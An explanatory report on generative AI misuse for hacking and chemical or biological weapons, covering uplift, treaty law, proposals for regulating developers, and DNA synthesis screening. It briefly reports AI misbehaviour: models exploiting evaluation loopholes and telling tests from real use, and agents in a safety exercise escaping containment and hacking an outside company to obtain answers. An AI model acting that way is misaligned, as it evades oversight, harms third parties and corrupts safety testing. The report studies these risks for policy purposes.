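# Misuse of generative AI for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, and the case for regulation

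## What dual use means for generative AI

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many examples and produces new material of the same kind, such as prose, computer code, molecular structures or protein sequences. Programmers use it to write and repair software, and chemists and biologists use it to look for medicines. The same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or develop a chemical or biological weapon. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how large that danger is and who should have to act on it. Much of the disagreement depends on a few concepts, several of which are older than AI.

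The central concept is dual use, the property of knowledge or a tool that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies used for both weapons of mass destruction and civilian purposes. Arms-control officials still use it in roughly that sense, for goods with a civilian and a military use. Writers on technology and society have since widened it to any tool with a benign main purpose that could also be used for harm its makers did not intend. Only the wider sense covers criminal hacking with no military aim, such as locking a hospital's computers for ransom.

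Chlorine is the usual example of dual use in chemistry. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and factories need it to make plastics. On 22 April 1915, German forces released around 160 tonnes of the same gas against Allied lines near Ypres. EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* begins its history of modern chemical warfare with that attack. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty against such weapons, still names chlorine as a security concern in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, because industry uses it worldwide and attackers have used it again in recent years.

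Computer security tools can be dual use too. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a vulnerability scanner checks a computer for a long list of known ones. A hospital's security staff run the scanner to learn what they must repair, and an intruder can run it to learn how to break in. Both get the same report, but only the staff have the hospital's permission. Generative AI poses the same problem. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), by researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examines what AI could contribute to each phase of a cyberattack. The researchers found that in many of the phases, the text or code that helps an intruder closely resembles what a model produces for harmless work, which makes it hard to build a filter that stops only the intruder.

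### Four kinds of system

Developers train language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, on large amounts of writing and program code. A model answers a written request by producing a likely continuation of the text, a fragment of a word at a time. These models can draft a letter, explain an error message or write a short program, and users only need to type a request in ordinary language.

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs by itself over many steps to reach a goal. The user gives it a goal, such as finding out why a shop's payment page fails and repairing it, and access to a computer. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. The agent produces finished work, such as altered files, a running program or an account of what is on a network, whereas a language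 model on its own would give advice and leave the user to carry it out.

A molecule generator takes a description of desired properties, such as blocking a certain enzyme without harming the liver, and produces chemical structures with a predicted score for each property. Often, one model proposes candidates, another scores them, and the first then proposes more like those that scored well. Chemists must still work out how to make a compound and test whether the predictions are correct. These systems are dual-use because the scoring can be reversed. Drug designers score compounds for toxicity in order to avoid it, but in 2022 researchers reported an experiment in which they rewarded it instead.

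Biological design tools work on the strings of letters that represent proteins, genes and genomes. Some predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Others generate a sequence that should have a shape or function the user specifies. Developers of vaccines and industrial enzymes use these tools to narrow thousands of possible experiments down to a few. The output means little to a layperson, and someone still has to turn it into living or working material in a laboratory. That work depends a good deal on tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice that written instructions do not convey.

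### Uplift and marginal risk

People broke into computers and made poisons long before any of these systems existed, so the fact that a model can help with such a task settles little. What matters is the comparison. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, and its simplest measure is a ratio:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

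In a hypothetical trial, 200 students have an hour to find a flaw that their teachers planted in a practice program. Half have manuals and a search engine, and the other half also have a language model. Ten of the 100 students without the model find the flaw, compared with 15 of the 100 with it. The uplift is 0.15 ÷ 0.10, or 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that the model made no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that students with the model succeeded less often.

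The ratio is easy to misread because it depends on what the comparison group can use. If the teachers had taken the search engine away from that group, perhaps only three of those hundred students would have succeeded, and the same model would have shown an uplift of 5. The ratio also doesn't show the starting level. It is 3 for a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and also for a rise from 30 in 100 to 90 in 100. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is undefined. Readers therefore need both success rates and a description of what the comparison group could use.

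Real trials are harder to run than this one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than fifty specialists, brought together by a US research group in June 2025. Several of them doubted that anyone could yet give clean, general estimates of uplift in biology, because so much depends on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge. One participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy dated from 2024 and had tested models from 2022. Measurement is also difficult in computer security, where the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts in the United States, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI adds to cyber capabilities.

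Uplift concerns a single task. Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what search engines, books and existing tools already make possible. It also depends on how many people try, how they fare at the remaining steps and how much damage each success does. In the invented example, suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt break-ins of this kind, and that only 1 in 50 of those who find a flaw gets past the victim's other defences, with or without AI. Without AI there are 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2 break-ins a year. With AI there are 3, so the model adds one. But if another 1,000 people try because the work is easier, the total rises to 6 and the model has added four, although the uplift is still 1.5. If the victims use the same model to find and repair their flaws first, the total could fall below the original two.

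### More attackers or worse attacks

AI could increase harm by enabling more people to cause it, or by enabling skilled people to do something worse. In the arithmetic above, the first change raises the number of successes and the second raises the damage each success does. The specialists whom the Federation of American Scientists convened made much the same distinction. Many thought that language models make harm easier for novices, people with little or no training in the field, while others worried more that biological design tools expand what experts can attempt.

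Analysts of hacking divide along similar lines. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the urgent problem is AI making existing methods of attack faster, cheaper and open to more people. It warns that defenders who fixate on machines that discover unknown flaws may prepare for the wrong threat. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) focused on more advanced capabilities. It argued that if software could run every stage of an attack at machine speed, states could get far more military value from cyberattacks, and attackers who can tolerate failures and collateral damage would gain more from unreliable tools than cautious organisations would.

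A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests may stop a novice but hardly hinder a government laboratory. Limits on who may use a specialist design tool do nothing to stop an amateur with a language model. Coding agents blur this distinction between novices and experts, though, because an agent that can do an expert's work can do it for a novice.

How much a developer can do about either kind of misuse depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests, record them, close accounts, or change the model for all users overnight. These measures are called safeguards. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Its weights are the numbers set by training, often many billions of them. A user can run the model unmonitored on a private machine and train it further until it no longer refuses anything, and the developer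 cannot recall the copies. Openness also has real uses. A hospital can keep patient records in the building, outside researchers can examine how the model works, and a laboratory with little money can adapt it without paying for each request. University groups release many biological design tools as open-weight models.

### What the law already forbids

Breaking into computers is a crime whatever tool is used. Many national hacking laws are based on a treaty that opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, the text of which is published in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2022). States that join must punish anyone who intentionally enters a computer system "without right", intercepts private data, damages data or seriously hinders a system from working. On an ordinary reading, a person who sends a coding agent into someone else's network commits the same offence as one who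 types the commands.

The Budapest treaty deals with the scanner too. Article 6 covers people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for these offences, but only if they intend it to be used to commit one, and it exempts the authorised testing or protection of a system. Researchers who look for flaws without permission are still legally exposed. Guinchard (2022), a legal scholar, argues that the debate is really about whether such research is necessary and proportionate, and proposes a public interest defence. The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect once 40 states have joined, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Việt Nam News reported in April 2026 that Viet Nam was only the third to ratify it.

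The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governs chemical weapons. Its ban depends on what someone intends to do with a chemical. Under the definitions that the OPCW publishes, any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion, and OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* states that it covers even chemicals that are on none of the convention's lists. The lists, known as schedules, identify chemicals for declarations, inspections and limits on trade.

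The Trench's *What is a CW*, an explainer on a disarmament website, points out that the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had future inventions in mind. A new compound proposed by a molecule generator is therefore a chemical weapon as soon as someone makes it to poison people, even if it is on no list. Enforcement is weaker than the definition. A few grams of an unlisted substance in a small laboratory fall under the ban but outside the routine declarations. The convention also binds states, which must each pass criminal laws to bind people and companies. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) found that 166 of 193 member states had reported such laws by 31 July 2025. Only 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, and 27 had reported none. Governments supply this information themselves, and only nine of those 27 had answered the latest request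 for it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no lists. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* reproduces its first article, under which states undertake never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins unless the type and amount are justified for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful uses. States may not help anyone else acquire such weapons, and they must prevent anyone from acquiring them on their own territory. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports that 189 states have joined. However, no international organisation implements the treaty, and the support unit has an approved staff of four.

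The convention also has no formal arrangements for checking compliance. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001, and a working group that decides by consensus is now trying again. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records objections from Iran and Russia in the group's recent sessions. Still, by the second day of the August 2026 meeting, delegates had provisionally agreed about nine-tenths of a draft report. The next session is due on 7–11 December 2026. According to the same account, the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared.

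Liability under these laws depends mostly on the purpose of the person who acts. A company that releases a general language model has built it mainly for other purposes and does not want anyone to commit a crime with it, so Article 6 of the Budapest treaty would not ordinarily apply to the company. Neither would the treaty's rule on aiding an offence, which also requires intent. Chemical suppliers, by contrast, can have duties that apply whatever their intentions. The OPCW gives reporting requirements and export controls as examples of what states may impose to keep vulnerable chemicals out of the wrong hands. Several legislatures have begun to write duties for AI developers into statute. Proposals for regulation disagree on whether developers should have duties of this kind in addition to the user's liability for the crime.

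## The case for binding rules on AI developers

Supporters of binding rules want legal duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. They argue that AI reduces the skill needed for a few kinds of attack that could kill very large numbers of people, and that punishing the attackers would not undo the harm. Developers could stop some attacks before they start, because they can test a model before release and monitor its use afterwards. But a developer would pay for only a small part of the damage from an attack, and one that spends heavily on prevention may fall behind competitors that don't. Supporters therefore think that voluntary promises are likely to weaken and that the law should set a minimum standard for all developers.

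Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has argued for binding rules on AI developers in a series of essays. Anthropic would have to obey the rules he proposes, and opponents suspect that large companies would profit from them. But he sets out each step of his argument and addresses the objections.

### Motive, skill and irreversible harm

Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that people with the ability may even be less likely to have the motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. He cites as exceptions Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed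 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they lacked the ability.

He fears that a sufficiently capable model will "break the correlation between ability and motive", because it could give the skill to a person who has a grievance but no training. He worries less about isolated facts than about patient guidance, like a technical support line that talks a customer through a repair, but over weeks or months. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This is a company's estimate about its own products, and controlled trials are a better test.

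The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that most people who want to kill strangers are impulsive, and a months-long laboratory project that might infect them first may not appeal to them. He grants that this could keep the number of attempts low, but calls it "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of September 2001 have shown patience.

The claim that the harm cannot be undone is strongest for contagious disease. A pathogen spreads by itself, but people have to detect it, develop vaccines and treat whole populations, so much of the damage comes before any response can work. Amodei does not make this claim about cyberattacks. He thinks they are much less likely to kill people, and that defenders have at least some hope of keeping up if they invest in AI themselves. Chemical weapons fall between the two because they can kill many people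 at once but do not spread from one victim to the next.

Developers can intervene earlier than the police. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Companies can also catch misuse after release. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic found among its users and disclosed. In one, a researcher was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. The company banned the accounts.

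Both forms of control have gaps. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. For an open-weight model, testing before release is the developer's last chance to catch such an ability.

### The expected-harm sum

How much prevention is worth depends on how much harm it prevents. For a rare and very damaging event, the usual estimate is a product of three numbers:

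expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 people or groups attempt an attack each year, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and that a successful attack does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is 10 × 1/10,000 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year. This is a long-run average, since an attack would succeed only about once in 1,000 years and almost every year would have no damage.

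If AI doubles the chance of success to 2 in 10,000, the expected harm rises to $200 million a year, and the added $100 million is the model's marginal risk. A safeguard that removed the increase would be worth up to $100 million a year. If easier work also doubled the number of attempts, the total expected harm would be $400 million a year. Nobody could detect these changes from a record of attacks, because a rate of one success in 1,000 years and a rate of one in 500 would both probably produce no successful attacks for decades. This is the main reason supporters of regulation don't want to wait for evidence from actual attacks.

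The same arithmetic is also the view's weak point. The answer depends on inputs that nobody knows well, and errors in them multiply.

| Invented inputs | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ten times lower | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $100,000 |
| As in the example | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |
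| Each ten times higher | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

Doubling the chance of success doubles the amount in each row. Safeguards that cost $50 million a year and fully cancelled the doubling would save $100,000 a year on the low inputs, or 1/500 of their cost, and $100 billion a year on the high inputs, or 2,000 times their cost. A factor of ten either way is a reasonable allowance for error, since the world has seen few attempts at mass killing with disease and no case of the kind that Amodei describes.

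Amodei replies that the possible loss is too large for ignorance to be reassuring. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But across millions of people and several years, he sees a serious risk of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", and he points out that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". Bengio and colleagues describe the choice less one-sidedly, as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

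The reply supports some rules better than others. Not knowing the inputs is a good reason to require tests, audits and incident reports that would help measure them. It is a weaker reason for costly restrictions, because nobody knows how much harm those would prevent either. Amodei's position changed along these lines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 he expected early legislation to create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic backed laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify going beyond disclosure, mostly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, in his view, threatened banks, infrastructure and national security.

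### Unpaid harm and competition

Even a developer that accepted the middle row of the table might not buy the safeguard, because most of an attack's damage would fall on people other than the developer's customers and shareholders. Economists call this a negative externality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $20 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm, and that the developer expects to bear 2 per cent of any damage through lawsuits and lost business. Society would gain a net $80 million from the safeguard, but the developer would spend $20 million to avoid $2 million in expected losses.

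Stronger liability would raise the developer's share, but only up to a point. A court cannot collect $100 billion from a company worth less than that, and victims would have to show that the harm would not have happened without the model. Amodei asks for "regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules" in a November 2026 essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate, agrees with him on this. Anthropic (2026) took the same position in its June legislative framework, under which complying with federal law would not give a company immunity from lawsuits in state courts.

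Competition makes the problem worse. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. Amodei writes that for some models they account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of answering users. Some rivals have classifiers and others don't, and when he wrote, nothing obliged a company to keep them. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company saves money by dropping its classifiers, whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone kept them.

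There is some experimental evidence that competitive pressure can make AI development less safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) set up a simplified race in which speed could come at the expense of safety, with three levels of maximum private risk. Falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe development. A stylised game leaves out influences such as reputation, customers who want safe products and employees who can leave.

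Amodei relies on those omitted forces in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, new recruits tell the companies they turned down that the practice influenced their choice, and those companies take an interest in it. Voluntary action has also grown. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. But an average improvement helps little if an attacker can choose the least careful supplier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company".

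A common legal minimum would remove the cost advantage of dropping a filter, at least among companies that one government can regulate. It would do less about developers abroad. For China, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres and better protection of model weights against theft. Those measures are meant to preserve the American lead, and they would not stop people from using a foreign open-weight model they have already downloaded.

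### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that AI models above a set amount of training computation should have to pass technical tests, as airliners must before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Misuse was a leading motive for the plan. Amodei described hacking as a danger already present and biological weapons as the one likely to follow.

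His emphasis had shifted by September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI but gives two other reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That figure resembles the damage term in the sum above, but the attacker in his scenario is the software, so laws against hacking would have no human culprit to deter.

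Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, brings the two concerns together in five principles for a law, which Stanton reports in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or put one to work internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, through a defined administrative process.
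- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for instance through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Testing with a power to block is the principle most relevant to misuse, and risk assessments and evaluators would support it. The two limits on pace mainly concern loss of control, though they would also give defenders more time. The power to stop training or internal use, which was not part of the June plan, also mainly concerns loss of control, because outsiders cannot ask a model for help with a weapon while it stays inside the company, unless someone steals it.

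Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of the plan. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on stronger ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that the 14 days fall well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. The gap fits the argument about competition, since a company that waits alone loses time to its rivals. Amodei opposes halting development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants any federal law to let US states go further in most areas.

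### Panjabi's triggers

Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, addresses only biological misuse. In October 2026 President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that the accord largely lets the companies decide what their safeguards should be and when a risk has become serious. He wants people to decide in advance which observations should trigger which actions.

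Panjabi takes the idea from an alert in 2023, when H5N1 infected a father in a remote Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual number of cases. He argues that the agreed trigger kept officials from ignoring a real outbreak or escalating a false one.

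He proposes three triggers for AI, each tied to specific measures. The first is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to overcome experimental problems that once required an expert's judgement. In response, he wants independent evaluators to attack models in tests before release. The second is an order to a DNA maker, or a run in an automated laboratory, involving a dangerous sequence that AI generated. This would call for watermarks and tracing for biological design tools. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, which would call for wider screening by DNA makers and by laboratories that take remote orders. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question would not count as a trigger, because someone with a written protocol still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory. He judges that AI has not yet removed those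 barriers.

Triggers partly avoid the problem of unknown inputs, since officials can agree on what would change their minds without agreeing on the chance of an attack. But officials still have to notice when a trigger has been met. They may need independent tests to learn that a novice has done an expert's work, and tracing to learn that AI designed a sequence. Much of what Panjabi pairs with the triggers would therefore have to exist before the triggers could work. A statute would also have to define "substantially", or the argument he wants to settle in advance would begin again during the crisis.

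### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest binding rules. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so with existing methods. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the bans could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

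Misuse plays a small part in this proposal. The summary mentions unauthorised cyberattacks once, as an ability that the agency would see removed from models, and does not mention biological or chemical weapons. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, states the aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement cited the same OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei. In that incident, more than a thousand agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to find answers to their assignment.

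A ban would still limit misuse of future systems by preventing their development, but it would do less about existing ones. A pause in development would leave today's hosted models in service and open-weight models on private machines, and Amodei's estimate of doubled or tripled chances concerned models available in 2025. If the main worry is novices using chatbots, the new agency's rules would need to cover existing products as well.

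## The case for controls on materials, laboratories and software

Limits on developers do little about models that people have already downloaded. A second view is that governments should put most of their effort into controlling the steps between a design and an attack. Someone with a dangerous design still has to obtain materials and get laboratory work done, and someone with a hacking program still needs a target with an unrepaired flaw. A DNA company can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the buyer used, if any. Supporters call the wider strategy resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

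Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for this strategy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect societies to manage AI much as they managed earlier general-purpose technologies, and they reject nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can obtain powerful models. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies a similar strategy to biology, aiming to make adversaries less confident that a biological attack would succeed, spread or bring them an advantage. But the paper also recommends binding rules for advanced AI models, so it supports only part of this view.

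### Why act after the design

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model strict enough to stop an attacker would also refuse many honest users, because it lacks the context to distinguish their requests. In their example, an attacker wants to trick a company's employee with a phishing email, a message that imitates a trustworthy sender. The attacker collects public information about the employee, asks a model for a persuasive email and then uses the stolen password. A marketing department might ask for much the same email, and only the attacker's own program contains the whole plan. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that refusals put off casual offenders, but they would rather improve email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

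This argument is convincing for phishing but less so for biology, where some requests have few legitimate uses. A developer can also ask for more context. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (Sudarshan and Hersman, GovAI, 2026) proposes requiring users to show proof of good laboratory safety before they get access to models with high-risk biological abilities. A DNA company also has to ask who the customer is when a stranger places an order. The argument therefore favours checks wherever someone can learn both who the customer is and what the order or request is for, which an AI company can sometimes do.

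A weapon design harms nobody until someone makes the weapon. In a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even if AI supplies the information, a biological attack still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge. Governments can act on all three now.

Such controls also work whether or not the attacker used AI, so their value depends much less on how large the uplift is. In the invented example from the previous section, attacks caused $100 million of expected harm a year without AI and $200 million with it. A perfect safeguard on the model would prevent the added $100 million. A control on materials that stopped half of all attacks would also prevent $100 million, and it would still prevent $50 million if AI turned out to add nothing.

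Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations altogether. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but no comparable record exists for catastrophes involving AI, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They want governments to choose measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

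Kapoor and Narayanan's last argument is about freedom. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They recall that the US government once tried to control encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Nuclear controls lasted because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect that controls on AI would have to become steadily more intrusive to keep working.

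Compulsory checks on DNA orders are also somewhat extraordinary by the first two of these tests. No known attacker has built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and the checks would burden companies that have done nothing wrong. But they are less restrictive than a ban on releasing a model. A check delays an order and costs the supplier a little, while a ban withholds the model from everyone.

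### How synthesis screening works

Laboratories used to get a gene by extracting it from an organism. Now researchers can type its sequence into a web page, and a company makes the DNA and mails it to them. In synthesis screening, DNA suppliers check what people order and who orders it. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a list of sequences of concern from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer is a real person with a plausible reason for the order, for example by looking up their employer and past publications. Staff follow up anything suspicious before the company ships the DNA. Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the spot, so screening has to cover these machines too.

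*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, explains why supporters of controls concentrate on DNA. Its authors and their research partners spent several months assessing more than 200 other possible points of intervention, including the sale of pipettes. They preferred DNA because nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, because only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and because a sequence reveals something about its purpose, while a pipette order reveals almost nothing.

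Free software can compare sequences quickly, but someone has to look into each buyer's background, which is the expensive part. According to a study that IFP cites, AI assistance reduced the cost of checking each customer from $14.04 to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy.

Many large suppliers already screen orders. They formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on voluntary safeguards. But each supplier pays for its own checks while everyone benefits, as with safeguards on AI models. In 2025, researchers posing as customers found that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other experts disputed the study's methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished tests led to the same general conclusion.

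### The law on synthesis screening

US rules depend on who pays for the research. The health department's guidance, explained in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, only recommends that suppliers and synthesizer makers check sequences and customers. In April 2024 the White House made screening by the supplier a condition of federal funding for life-science research. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented the measure partly as a protection against misuse of AI. President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework in May 2025, and the replacement appeared on 5 November 2026.

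NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), from a provider of training for researchers, describe who has to do what:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers.
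- Suppliers must have a verified screener check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the sequence. They must also confirm who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A new benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes the technical standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests the screeners. The health department publishes the list of approved suppliers.

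The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. NTI considers this an improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

The policy exempts privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Many suppliers will probably screen all their customers for convenience, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has no duty to screen anyone. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University criticizes the policy for leaving out synthesizers already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes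 the move from voluntary checks to verified ones, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would extend the duty beyond federally funded research. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate version, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Big Think reports that it would add audits and fines of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Congress has passed neither bill. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. A statute would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which a later president could revise alone.

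Europe has moved more slowly. The European Union's Biotech Act, an otherwise largely deregulatory package, would require screening, but it was still only a proposal as of June 2026. The United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024. Its government has since named compulsory screening as a priority but had not imposed it by June 2026. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the biological and chemical weapons treaties and a UN Security Council resolution already oblige governments to control synthetic DNA, and that they should do so through screening.

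US rules may reach foreign suppliers even without a new treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep their American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US research grants.

### The June 2026 letter

On 3 June 2026 a large group of scientists, technology executives and former officials sent Congress a letter, reproduced in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They asked Congress to require DNA suppliers and synthesizer manufacturers to screen sequences and customers before shipping. They also wanted suppliers to record orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. They asked Congress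 to act during the current session and suggested that states consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

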